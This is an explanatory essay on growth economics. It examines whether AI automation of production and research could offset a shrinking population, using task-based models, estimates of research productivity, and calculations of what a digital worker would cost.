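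A population could realistically shrink by 1 percent a year, at least for a time. If women have 1.5 children on average, each generation is about 71 percent as large as the one before. With 30 years between generations and no migration, the population eventually falls by about 1.1 percent a year. China's population may shrink at nearly that rate for the rest of this century. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports a UN projection that it will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100. The world's population would shrink by 1 percent a year only if today's rich-country fertility became the global average, which the UN does not expect this century.

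### Finding new Einsteins

A shrinking population need not immediately mean fewer researchers, because most people who could do research never get the chance. Jones calls the search for this unused talent "finding new Einsteins" and identifies three places to look.

The developing world is the largest potential source of new researchers. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about 1 billion people, and China and India each have at least as many. As these countries and others get richer, Jones can imagine the number of researchers in the world rising three- to sevenfold. With λ/β at one third, that would eventually raise incomes by 44 to 91 percent. If half of the gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth during that century.

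Women are another source. They made up less than 3 percent of US inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016. Jones cites an estimate by Jean-Félix Brouillette that removing the barriers behind this gap could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to US growth over the next century. The third source is children who never meet an inventor. Alexander Bell and colleagues found that early contact with careers in invention strongly affects who becomes an inventor, and that girls, children of some races and children from poor neighbourhoods get less of it, even when they do as well in mathematics as other children.

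These estimates overlap, since many of the missing researchers in China and India are women. They also cannot simply be added to the 0.7 points that a rising research share contributed in the past, because finding new Einsteins is one way for that share to keep rising. Part of the gain has already occurred, since China's research workforce has been growing, which is why the worldwide slowdown in research looks so mild. And if China's population falls by more than half by 2100, there will be far fewer potential researchers to find there.

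Better education could also help. In a 2026 paper summarised by IIASA, a research institute in Austria, Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz argue that societies can thrive with fewer births if they invest strongly in education and productivity. Jones's accounting supports this argument for countries where people still spend few years in school, but less so for countries where schooling has levelled off. These reserves of talent are also all limited.

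If the world's population stayed constant and β were 3, a sevenfold increase in researchers could keep technology growing at 1 percent a year for about 65 years. A threefold increase could do so for about 37 years.

### The gap that AI would have to fill

If the number of researchers instead rose sevenfold over a century, Jones's most generous case, and the population stayed constant, the same values as before would give average growth in technology and incomes of about 0.8 percent a year. To keep incomes growing at 2 percent, AI would have to supply the other 1.2 points. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year while the share of people in research rose sevenfold, growth would average 0.6 percent and the gap would be 1.4 points. Once the new talent had run out, the gap would widen towards the full 2 points.

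The gap looks larger when measured in research effort. With λ/β at one third, technology can grow by 2 percent a year only if effective research effort grows by 6 percent a year. At that rate, research effort doubles about every 12 years and rises about 400-fold in a century. If the share of people in research has stopped rising, a population growing by 1 percent a year contributes 1 of those 6 percentage points, and a constant population contributes none. If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, AI would have to raise effective research effort per person by 7 percent a year.

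## Why has past automation not made growth accelerate?

Machines have been taking over human work for at least two centuries, so past automation may offer evidence on how AI might affect growth. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all replaced people in some of their work, yet US incomes kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

The simplest model of automation predicts something different. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built it to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. In that paper, only countries with high productivity adopt machines that save labour, which puts them further ahead. Aghion and colleagues simplify the model and use it to study growth over time. Production consists of many tasks. At first only people can do a task, but once someone has automated it, a unit of capital can take the place of a unit of labour. Output is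 then

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

The exponent α now measures the share of tasks, weighted by importance, that machines do. Suppose that A grows at the rate g and the workforce is constant. Output then grows at g plus α times the growth rate of capital. The build-up of capital amplifies technical progress, as before, so long-run growth is

g_Y = g/(1−α)

Capital also earns a share α of income. Each step of automation raises α, so it should raise both growth and capital's share. If g is 1.33 percent a year and machines do a third of the tasks, the economy grows by 2 percent a year and capital earns 33 percent of income. When machines do half the tasks, growth should be 2.7 percent and capital's share 50 percent. Growth should be 4 percent when machines do two thirds of the tasks, and more than 13 percent when they do nine tenths.

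Past automation has not made growth accelerate. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that the growth rate of output per person and labour's share of income both stay roughly constant over long periods. Trammell and Korinek describe these "Kaldor facts" as features of more than two centuries of industrial growth. A model of automation has to explain why these facts held while machines took over one task after another.

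Zeira's version fails because it assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1, which means buyers spend the same fraction of their income on each task however cheap it becomes. An automated task therefore keeps its share of spending, and capital's share of income can only rise as more tasks are automated.

### A model in which every task is needed

Aghion and colleagues assume instead that tasks are complements, so ρ is below zero. Number the tasks from 0 to 1 and let X_i be the amount done of task i. Output is

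Y = A [∫ X_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

where the integral adds up all the tasks. Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" production function, because the tasks in shortest supply limit the total.

Machines do the share b of the tasks and people do the rest. All tasks are equally important, so firms spread each input evenly. Each automated task gets K/b units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1−b) workers. Hence

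Y = A [b (K/b)^ρ + (1−b) (L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Collecting the terms in b gives

Y = A [(BK)^ρ + (CL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

with B = b^((1−ρ)/ρ) and C = (1−b)^((1−ρ)/ρ).

B and C show how automation changes the effective amounts of capital and labour. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, B is 1/b² and C is 1/(1−b)². When the automated share, b, rises from one half to three quarters, C rises from 4 to 16, as if every worker had become four times as productive. B falls from 4 to about 1.8, as if more than half the capital had disappeared.

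This is surprising, because automation seems to improve machines. But halving the number of tasks left to people puts twice as many workers on each one and leaves half as many tasks that depend on scarce labour. Each change doubles what labour can contribute, so together they quadruple it. Capital can now do more tasks, but the same machines are spread more thinly across them. When tasks are complements, the thinner spread matters more than the wider use. If tasks were substitutes, the result would be the reverse.

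Automation still raises output, as long as there is enough capital for each automated task to get more capital than each remaining task gets labour. Automating a task then replaces scarce labour with abundant capital.

In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa proved that steady growth with constant income shares requires technical progress that acts like an increase in labour, unless the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. Yet engines, tractors and computers improved equipment and barely changed workers themselves. The task model solves this puzzle by showing how better machinery can have the effect that Uzawa's theorem requires, a contribution Trammell praises in a published review of Aghion and colleagues.

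### Baumol's cost disease and the race

In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow growth, including many services, take up more of it. This is called *Baumol's cost disease*. As manufactured goods become cheaper, people buy more of them, but not enough to keep the goods' share of spending from falling, so a growing part of household budgets goes to things that have not become cheaper.

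In the task model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is

(b/(1−b))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Automation raises the first factor. Investment raises K/L, which lowers the second factor because ρ is negative. More capital makes the output of automated tasks so cheap that spending on it falls as a share of the total. Capital's share therefore rises only if the effect of automating new tasks outweighs the effect of cheaper output from tasks already automated.

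The table follows one round of this race, with ρ at −1 and both A and L set at 1.

| Stage | Share automated | Capital | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 162 | 67 | 33% |
| Machines take over half the remaining tasks | 95% | 162 | 124 | 69% |
| Investment catches up | 95% | 722 | 267 | 33% |

At first, output nearly doubles and most of the income goes to the owners of machines. The higher output then funds more machines, and as they become less scarce, each one earns less. Once capital has risen about four and a half times, its share of income is back at a third and output is four times its starting level.

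Farming is the usual example of an automated sector that shrinks. It employed about 41 percent of the US workforce in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, according to government figures in Quartz (2026). Part of that decline would have happened without cost disease, because tractors reduce the number of farm workers needed even if people spend the same share of income on food. But farming's share of output has also been falling towards zero, as the model predicts.

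Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War. (Benjamin Jones also co-wrote the 2019 chapter.) Calculation has become so much cheaper that the cost disease alone should have made spending on computers negligible. That spending has stayed high in advanced economies, which Jones and Liu attribute to computers taking over more and more tasks.

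### Steady growth with nearly everything automated

Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that starts with no automation. Each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do, just large enough for C, the multiplier on labour, to grow by 2 percent a year. Growth settles at a steady rate, even though the share of tasks done by machines approaches 100 percent. Capital's share of income rises from zero but levels off at about a third. People still earn about two thirds of all income for doing an ever smaller fraction of the tasks, because output depends on those tasks and only people can do them.

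With ρ at −1, machines would have to take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. They would do 63 percent of all tasks after a century, 87 percent after two and 95 percent after three. Capital's share would level off at a third if, for example, the economy invested 21 percent of its output and 5 percent of the capital stock wore out each year.

The workforce in this simulation never grows. If automation could continue at this pace, incomes would keep rising by 2 percent a year with a constant population, which is impossible in semi-endogenous theory if only people do research. But the model takes the pace of automation as given and leaves out the research needed to invent the machines. If each new machine is harder to invent than the last, a constant number of researchers cannot keep up the pace unless automation also makes research more productive.

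The steady path also requires automation to take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so that fewer tasks are automated each year and some always remain. Investment must keep up with automation too. In the example just given, the limit is about 8 percent of the remaining tasks a year, which would correspond to growth of 16 percent. Beyond that, there would be too few machines to take full advantage of automation, and capital's share would approach 100 percent.

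The most restrictive condition is that A is constant, so that automation is the only form of technical progress. Aghion and colleagues concede that this is too extreme. Farmers went from the plough to the tractor to the combine harvester and then to satellite guidance, and much of that progress made machines better at work that machines were already doing.

When A also grows, steady growth generally breaks down. In another simulation, A grows by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds at the speed that keeps capital's share of income constant. The growth rate then rises faster and faster. Along this path, output growth equals the growth of A plus b times the growth of capital. This is Zeira's equation with the automated share in place of capital's share, so growth accelerates again even though capital's share of income stays constant. Complementary tasks alone therefore don't explain why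 past automation has not made growth accelerate.

### When the machines also improve

Aghion and colleagues suggest that improvements in existing machines may raise the productivity of capital alone, rather than overall productivity, A. Growth can stay steady if these gains exactly offset the effect of spreading capital more thinly across tasks. They admit that such an exact offset looks like a coincidence.

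In Jones and Liu's full model of this idea, capital's share of income is b/Z, where Z is an average of machines' productivity at the tasks they do. Automation increases capital's share by raising b, while better machines reduce it by raising Z. Growth is steady when b and Z rise at the same percentage rate and the fraction of tasks left to people falls at a constant rate.

Since b can never exceed 1, Z must also approach a ceiling, which is 3 when capital's share is a third. Jones and Liu show that individual machines can still improve without limit if people automate the easiest tasks first, because machines for later tasks then start out less productive and hold down the average. This helps explain the balance, but the balance still requires the starting productivity of new machines to fall in a particular way.

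They also applied the model to US data for 1947 to 2019, calculating the values of b and Z that would reproduce output per hour and labour's share of income. From the late 1940s to the early 1990s, b and Z rose at broadly similar rates. Between 2000 and 2010, automation surged while Z fell, as if the new machines were barely cheaper than the workers they replaced. Growth was weak and labour's share dropped. After 2010, b and Z rose together again, but more slowly. This is a useful interpretation of the data but not a test of the model, because two unknown series can always be chosen to match two observed ones.

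Capital's share has not been perfectly constant either. Aghion and colleagues tried to reproduce its ups and downs by switching automation on and off every 30 years in their model. Trammell's review calls this rather ad hoc and argues that it hides a strength of the simpler version, in which capital's share rises towards a limit. Thomas Piketty and others have found that the actual share rose over the long run, along with capital per unit of output. In a standard model, both could rise together only if capital and labour were already substitutes, which most other evidence contradicts. In the task model, both can rise even when capital and labour are complements.

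The industry evidence is less informative. Carmakers bought more than 56 percent of new industrial robots in 2014, yet across US industries robot adoption had little correlation with changes in capital's share from 2004 to 2014. The two forces may have roughly cancelled, but robots may also still have been too few to matter, or weaker unions and greater market power may have moved the shares more than automation did.

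### New tasks for people

Automation may also have failed to raise growth because people kept finding new things to do. In Zeira's formula, growth depends on the *share* of tasks that machines do, which can stay constant even as machines take over more tasks. Suppose machines do 33 of 100 tasks. If they take over 10 more while people take up 30 new ones, machines do 43 of 130 tasks, which is still about 33 percent.

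In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) explain why automation and the creation of new tasks might keep pace with each other. In their model, researchers can either automate existing tasks or create new ones in which people have an advantage over machines. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which reduces the reward for automating further and raises the reward for inventing work that people can do, so the economy tends to return to balance. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines in the model end up doing everything.

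In a 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate how much work people lost to automation and how much they gained from new tasks. Gunn's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* reports that the two effects were equal in size from 1947 to 1987, when total wages per head grew by 2.5 percent a year. From 1987 to 2017, automation displaced more work and new tasks replaced much less of it. In manufacturing, displacement alone cut the demand for labour by about 30 percent. Total wages per head grew by only 1.33 percent a year in this period, according to Gunn.

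The new-task explanation fits the first period well. In the second, automation pulled ahead of new tasks, so growth should have sped up under Zeira's formula, but productivity growth slowed. Something else may have held it back, but the creation of new tasks is unlikely to be the whole reason growth stayed steady before. The estimates are also indirect, since Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the changes in tasks from industry totals.

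Trammell and Korinek accept that new tasks have mattered. They warn that anyone who forecasts AI by counting how fast it automates the jobs in today's catalogues may badly underestimate how much work is left to automate, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. But they doubt that this can continue indefinitely. They suggest that many modern office jobs are specialised descendants of the work of a "scribe" or a "philosopher", and use the same human abilities. People have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and once machines match all of them, machines can do any new task that a person could do.

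This reply is convincing for work that customers value only for its result, but weaker where they want a person to do it, as they may in childcare, sport or religious services. Where customers don't mind who does the work, new tasks can preserve a role for human labour only while people can do something that machines cannot. Steady growth in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues depends on the same condition, since it lasts only while b stays below 1.

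## Can gradual automation of research take the place of population growth?

Machines already do some research tasks. Aghion and colleagues mention ordering supplies, analysing data, solving equations and sequencing genomes. If machines keep taking over such tasks, a constant number of researchers could achieve more each year, and growth might no longer need a growing population.

To study this, Aghion and colleagues apply their task model to the search for ideas. They simplify the rest of the economy, so that goods need only labour and technology (Y = A L). With λ at 1, technology grows at the rate

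g_A = A^(−β) [(BK)^ρ + (CR)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is the number of researchers and K the machines they use. B and C are the same multipliers as before, except that b is now the share of *research* tasks that machines do. The product CR is effective human research, which rises as automation concentrates researchers on fewer tasks.

The model again treats tasks as complements, with ρ below zero. If ρ were above zero, research could do without people, and investment in machines would be enough to make growth explode without further automation. As evidence for complements, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and estimated ρ to be below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. That work studied how the contributions of different people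 combine, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines.

### A single burst or a steady pace

Suppose machines take over half of the research tasks still left to people, raising b from 50 to 75 percent, and automation then stops. With ρ at −1, C quadruples, which has the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers. Growth rises for a time, but as ideas get harder to find it falls back to its long-run rate of n/β, which is zero if the population is constant. With β at 3, technology ends up 59 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

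Growth lasts only if automation continues. Let machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks each year. (This θ has nothing to do with the constant in the 1995 equation for ideas.) C then grows at the rate

g_C = −θ(1 − ρ)/ρ

which equals 2θ when ρ is −1. Effective human research grows at g_C + n, and technology grows steadily when that matches the rate at which ideas get harder to find, βg. Hence

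g = (g_C + n)/β

Without automation, the growth rate is n/β, where n is population growth. The rate of automation is added to n one for one, so growth can continue even when n is zero. In that case, a constant number of researchers is spread over fewer and fewer tasks, and the number of researchers per remaining task grows exponentially.

For example, if the population is constant, ρ is −1, θ is 0.5 percent and β is 0.5, effective human research grows by 1 percent a year and technology by 2 percent. Automation is gradual enough that, after a century, people would still do about 61 percent of the research tasks they do today.

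### When machines become the scarce input

This result also requires machine input to grow faster than effective human research, because research needs every task and the scarcer input limits its growth. Aghion and colleagues state this condition in a footnote and give β below 1 as a case where it holds. Their chapter does not work through higher values of β, so the calculations that follow are derived from the published model.

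If the economy invests a constant share of its output, capital grows at the same rate as output. With a constant population, output grows as fast as technology, so machine input grows at g_C/β, which is faster than g_C only if β is below 1.

| β | Remaining research tasks automated each year | Growth of effective human research | Growth of technology according to the formula | Growth of machine input | Does the formula hold? |
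|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 2% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.33% | 0.33% | No |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 2% | 2% | No |

The last row uses the growth rate that AI would need to sustain and a β close to the economy-wide estimate by Bloom and colleagues. Machines would have to halve the share of research tasks left to people every 23 years. Even then the formula fails, because machine input would grow by only 2 percent a year, but research effort would have to grow by 6 percent.

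Researchers could respond by doing some of the machines' tasks themselves. Trammell and Korinek explain that in the production of goods, people and machines become perfect substitutes at the margin when automation outpaces investment. In research, total effort would then be the sum of people and machines, and automating further tasks would add nothing. Growth would depend on how fast machines accumulate, which is too slow to maintain the growth rate if β is 3. Starting from 1 percent a year, technology would improve by 73 percent in a century, and its growth rate would fall to a third of a percent. With a constant number of researchers and no help from machines, it would improve by 59 percent, and its growth rate would fall to a quarter of a percent.

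Other reasonable values of β do not change the result. If Ekerdt and Wu are right that λ/β is 0.6, β is about 1.7 when λ is 1, which is still too high. Putting A in front of the whole production function makes capital grow 1.5 times as fast as technology, which raises the limit on β only to 1.5. Computer chips, with a β of 0.2, easily meet the condition but are a small part of the economy.

### Can cheaper computing supply the machines?

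The calculation so far assumes that a given amount of capital always does the same amount of research. But computers have become far cheaper, so a research budget that grows by 2 percent a year can buy computing that grows much faster than that. If q is the annual rate of improvement in how much research a given amount of capital can do, machine input grows at g + q. With β at 3 and a constant population, 2 percent growth requires q to be more than 4 percent a year.

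In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. In the computer industry, the gap has been at least 9.5 points a year since the late 1980s. With β at 3, machine input can support long-run growth of at most q/2, half the rate at which research machines improve. If they improved by 3.6 percent a year, the limit would be 1.8 percent, just short of the target. At 9.5 percent, it would be almost 4.8 percent.

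Recent growth in computing has been faster still. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the total capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, a growth rate of roughly 130 percent a year. Some of this growth came from higher spending, and spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

Making computers cheaper also takes research, but β is low for chips, at 0.2, so progress would slow only gradually if the number of researchers stayed constant. Growth in chip density would then take about 110 years to fall from 35 percent a year to 4 percent. If density is a fair guide to how useful computers are in research, and if physical limits do not stop progress first, computing could meet the condition for about a century with no population growth.

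Laboratories also need machines that are not computers. Benjamin Jones puts labour at about two thirds of research spending and notes that much of the rest goes on buildings, materials and instruments such as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. With ρ at −1, if AI became infinitely productive at all the tasks that machines and other non-labour inputs now do, the pace of progress would initially rise by 125 percent. If AI could do only half of those tasks, the rise would be 44 percent. Cheap computing could therefore remove the shortage of machines in mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, but it would help much less in drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is experiments.

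### Does AI replace population growth or multiply it?

Charles Jones, in his 2022 review, uses a version of the model in which tasks are easier to substitute for one another (ρ = 0). Long-run growth is then

g = n/(β − b)

In this version, economic growth depends on the share of research tasks that machines do (b), whereas in the weak-link version it depends on how fast that share rises. More automation raises the economic growth that a given rate of population growth (n) can support, but if n is zero and b is below β, long-run economic growth is also zero. With β at 3 and population growing by 1 percent a year, raising b from zero to almost 100 percent increases economic growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent.

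If b reaches β, growth explodes. In Jones's example, β is two thirds, so machines would need to do two thirds of the research. But the estimated β for the US economy is about 3, and machines cannot do more than 100 percent of the tasks. Partial automation of research could therefore never trigger an explosion at that β in this simple version, which leaves out the automation of goods production.

Jones also considers AI that replaces people in every research and production task. Income would then reach infinity at a finite date, unless there is a limit to how productive ideas can be. With such a limit, machines would find the best possible idea, and further growth would come from building more machines.

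His main reservation about the partial version is that US growth has not risen, even though computers, lasers and the internet have automated parts of research for decades. Growth might have slowed without them, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

This history also affects the estimate of β. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which does not capture the gain from concentrating people on fewer tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of all tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If research followed the same path and ρ was −1, effective research effort grew about 3.4 percentage points a year faster than Bloom and colleagues measured. Ideas must then have become harder to find at a faster rate than their figures imply, which puts β between 5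 and 6. With β in that range and a constant population, automation at the same pace would sustain growth of only about 0.6 percent a year. With β at 3, it would sustain 1.1 percent, provided that machines were plentiful.

The 1.7 percent figure is very uncertain. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades. They call this their "heroic measurement". The figure also covers business as a whole, and research may have been automated faster or slower.

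All these calculations take the pace of automation as given. Jones and Tonetti go further and make it depend on research. In their model, new ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so firms give machines more tasks in both production and research. The extra output then pays for more research. When the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, long-run growth in income per person is

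g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

as long as Φ (phi) is below 1. Φ measures the strength of the whole feedback from ideas to machines, output and further ideas. With their figures for private business, Φ is 0.95, so incomes eventually grow 19 times as fast as the population. If the population is constant, growth eventually fades to zero.

But with Φ so close to 1, growth would fade very slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's one-equation approximation of their model, growth of 2 percent a year would still be about 1.8 percent after a century with a constant population. For practical purposes, automation would have taken the place of population growth. If the pace of automation were half the estimate, however, Φ would be about 0.57 and growth would fall to roughly 1 percent after a century. If the pace were only slightly above 1.7 percent, Φ would exceed 1 and growth would not require an increase in population. The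 available measurements of past automation are too rough to tell these cases apart.

### How much research does AI do now?

Applying the model to AI requires knowing what share of research tasks machines do and how fast that share is rising. Most of the recent evidence is instead about how many researchers use AI.

*Elsevier reports*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a 2025 survey of 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier. About 58 percent used AI. The most common uses were finding recent research (61 percent), collecting and summarising literature (51 percent) and preparing grant applications (41 percent). Researchers preferred to do the creative work themselves. Elsevier's account, *How AI is transforming researchers daily work*, adds that people still frame the questions and judge the quality of the results.

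In early 2026, fewer social scientists used AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a project, than chatbots. PolicyViz's *Key findings from APPAM's 2026 member survey on AI in public policy* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists conducted in February and March. More than 80 percent had tried chatbots in their research, but 20 percent had adopted coding agents.

These figures do not give a value for b. A researcher who asks a chatbot to summarise ten papers may still choose the papers, check the summary and decide how to use it, so AI speeds up the task without fully automating it. Such a one-time gain in speed raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. The surveys also cover the tasks researchers choose to give AI, which may be far fewer than current systems can do.

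Tests of AI systems come closer to measuring b. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that Benjamin Jones discusses, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 gradable tasks. The best AI system at the time could do 21 percent of the work. AI has improved greatly since then, so this figure is a starting point rather than a current estimate. The benchmark also covers only one field, which depends heavily on computers, and replicating a paper doesn't involve choosing what to study.

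Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 study that found scientists and researchers to be the most exposed to language models among 11 groups of occupations. Exposure indicates where AI could help, but it does not show that machines have replaced anyone. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) stresses that although computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He expects growth to accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

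Faster work by individual researchers may also add less to the common stock of ideas than it seems to. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI were more productive and advanced faster in their careers, but research as a whole became narrower. If more scientists work on the same questions, they are more likely to duplicate one another's discoveries. That would lower λ in the growth formula and offset part of the gain from automation.

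## What happens if machines can do all the work of producing goods?

If machines could do all the work of producing goods, including building more machines, scarce labour would no longer limit output, and output could grow without a larger population or new ideas. Trammell and Korinek describe it as a robust prediction that growth would then rise dramatically and labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

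### Capital that reproduces itself

In the simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for people:

Y = AK + BL

A is the output a unit of capital produces in a year, and B is the output of a worker. Since people can turn output into more machines, A also measures how many machines one machine can build in a year. With a fixed number of workers, BL eventually becomes negligible and output is roughly AK, so economists call this an *AK economy*. It has no diminishing returns to capital, because a new machine doesn't need a person to operate it.

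If the economy saves a share s of its output and a fraction δ (delta) of its capital wears out each year, long-run growth is

g_Y = sA − δ

Even in this model, full automation does not guarantee explosive growth. If people save 20 percent of output and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, growth is 5 percent a year when A is 0.5 and 35 percent when A is 2. Explosive growth requires an A of at least 1.75. At 0.25, investment would only replace worn-out capital, and growth would be zero.

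These growth rates are constant, but better technology can raise A. If A improves at the rate g, growth becomes g + sA − δ and keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues give this as an example of what they call a Type I explosion. If A starts at 0.5 and improves by 2 percent a year, growth is 7 percent at first and passes 30 percent after about 60 years. A is also likely to improve, because developers have more to gain from making machines more productive once labour no longer limits output.

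The saving rate matters just as much. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy that grows by 18 percent a year after full automation, with A at 0.5 and depreciation at 10 percent. Their formula implies that households save 56 percent of output. If households saved 20 percent, the economy would not grow. Trammell and Korinek note that saving could rise, because automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more. Saving could also fall if retired people who want to spend their wealth own most of the capital.

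Nobody has observed the A of a fully automated economy, but researchers have estimated how fast its machinery could multiply. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that robots and factories could double about once a year with current physical technology, if AI did all the thinking. They report that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post AGI growth* reports a similar figure to their one-year estimate for an economy with free labour, derived from tables of what each industry buys from the others.

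Machines that could double their number in a year would not by themselves produce explosive growth. If the machines only built more machines and doubled in number every year, A would be about 0.75. An economy that saved 20 percent of its output would then grow by about 10 percent a year. To grow by 30 percent a year, it would have to save nearly half its output.

### How completely must machines replace people?

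Machines only need to be gross substitutes for people, with σ above 1, not perfect ones. In the earlier example, capital grows, labour is fixed and each has a weight of one half. If output in that example is multiplied by A and σ is 2, each additional machine adds less than the one before, but never less than A/4. If σ is 0.5, the amount added falls towards zero. Investment can sustain growth on its own only if there is such a minimum and it is high enough. With saving of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the minimum must exceed 0.25 for growth to continue and reach 1.75 for growth of 30 percent.

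Trammell and Korinek describe a model by William Nordhaus in which AI raises σ from below 1 to above 1. Output growth then switches from the slower to the faster of two rates: the rate at which capital can reproduce itself and the rate at which technology makes workers more productive.

Alternatively, machines might replace people in making machines, while consumer goods still need workers. If the capital stock then grows by 35 percent a year and α is one third, consumption grows by about 12 percent a year and labour keeps a constant share of income. But this requires σ to be exactly 1 in the production of consumer goods. If σ were lower, consumption could in the long run grow only as fast as workers became more productive.

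### When would robots be worth building?

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) gives one of the first estimates of growth with machine workers. In its simplest version, output depends on labour (with an exponent of 0.25), computers (0.02) and other capital (0.5). The exponents sum to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson deliberately chose this conservative assumption, which rules out an AK economy.

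The price of computers halves every two years. At first, computers that could do a person's job cost too much for anyone to buy, and the world economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once they are cheap enough, they take over the role of labour, and the exponent on computers rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Growth rises to 45 percent a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people keep some jobs, and those jobs have an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

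Almost all of this growth comes from the falling price of the computers that replace workers. If the price halved every four years, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 25 percent. If the price stopped falling, growth would return to about 4.3 percent.

Robots could also become worth building without getting cheaper, because wages rise. Erdil and Besiroglu put US output in 2019 at $20 trillion, capital at $70 trillion, the number of workers at 180 million and the labour share at 70 percent. On these figures, the average worker earns about $78,000 a year and a dollar of capital earns 8.6 cents, so a robot that does one person's work and lasts as long as other capital is worth building if it costs less than about $900,000.

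In Trammell and Korinek's model, this limit rises in proportion to capital per worker. If capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year, even a $10 million robot becomes worthwhile after about 120 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will eventually pay, as long as machines that can do all human work can be built at some cost, however high. Their conclusion assumes that wages keep rising. If a shrinking population capped technology and capital per worker rose by only another 59 percent, as technology does in Jones's example, the limit would stop rising at about $1.4 million.

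A robot that is only just worth building would do little for growth. At $900,000 it earns no more than other capital, and an economy that relied on such robots and saved 20 percent of its output could not replace the capital that wears out. Explosive growth would require far cheaper machine workers.

### What would a digital worker cost?

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much cheaper. They call an AI system that does as much work as one person a *digital worker*, and they assume no technical progress. Output is

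Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

with α at 0.3, and L now includes digital workers. A is again the overall level of technology, not output per unit of capital. A share f of all investment goes into digital workers, which cost c dollars each, and the rest goes into other capital. Leaving depreciation aside,

dL/dt = s f Y/c and dK/dt = s (1−f) Y

Long-run growth is fastest when f equals labour's exponent, 0.7. Digital workers and other capital then grow at the same rate, and so does output:

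g_Y = 0.54 A s/c^0.7

The US figures imply that A is about 2,337, measured in dollars and workers, so g_Y is about 1,262 s/c^0.7. For growth of at least 30 percent, a digital worker must therefore cost

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

An economy that saved all its output could afford to pay $150,000. With saving of 20 percent, the limit is $15,000.

To estimate the actual cost, Erdil and Besiroglu start with Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. They estimate that a dollar spent on AI chips and electricity buys about 2 × 10^18 calculations. At that rate, a year of brain-equivalent computation costs $15,000, so a saving rate of 20 percent would be just enough. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

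However, $15,000 is the cost of a year's work, while the condition applies to the cost of adding a worker to the stock. The chip in this calculation costs $30,000, uses $30,000 of electricity over three years and does the work of 1.6 brains, so a digital worker costs $37,500 over the life of the chip, or $18,750 without the electricity. With one of these figures in place of the $15,000, the required saving rate is between 23 and 38 percent, depending on whether the electricity counts as investment or as a running cost.

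Chips have become cheaper since 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the cost of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and *The industrial explosion* gives about two years. At those rates, $37,500 would fall to between $13,000 and $16,000 in the three years to 2026. If chip prices followed the trend, their fall has roughly made up for the error, but strong demand may have kept them higher.

The table shows how growth depends on the cost of a digital worker, before depreciation.

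| Cost of a digital worker | What the cost covers | Saving needed for 30% growth | Growth if saving is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Original estimate, or a chip and its electricity at 2026 trend prices | 20% | 30% |
| $30,000 | The same, plus a $15,000 robot | 32% | 19% |
| $37,500 | A chip and its electricity at 2023 prices | 38% | 16% |
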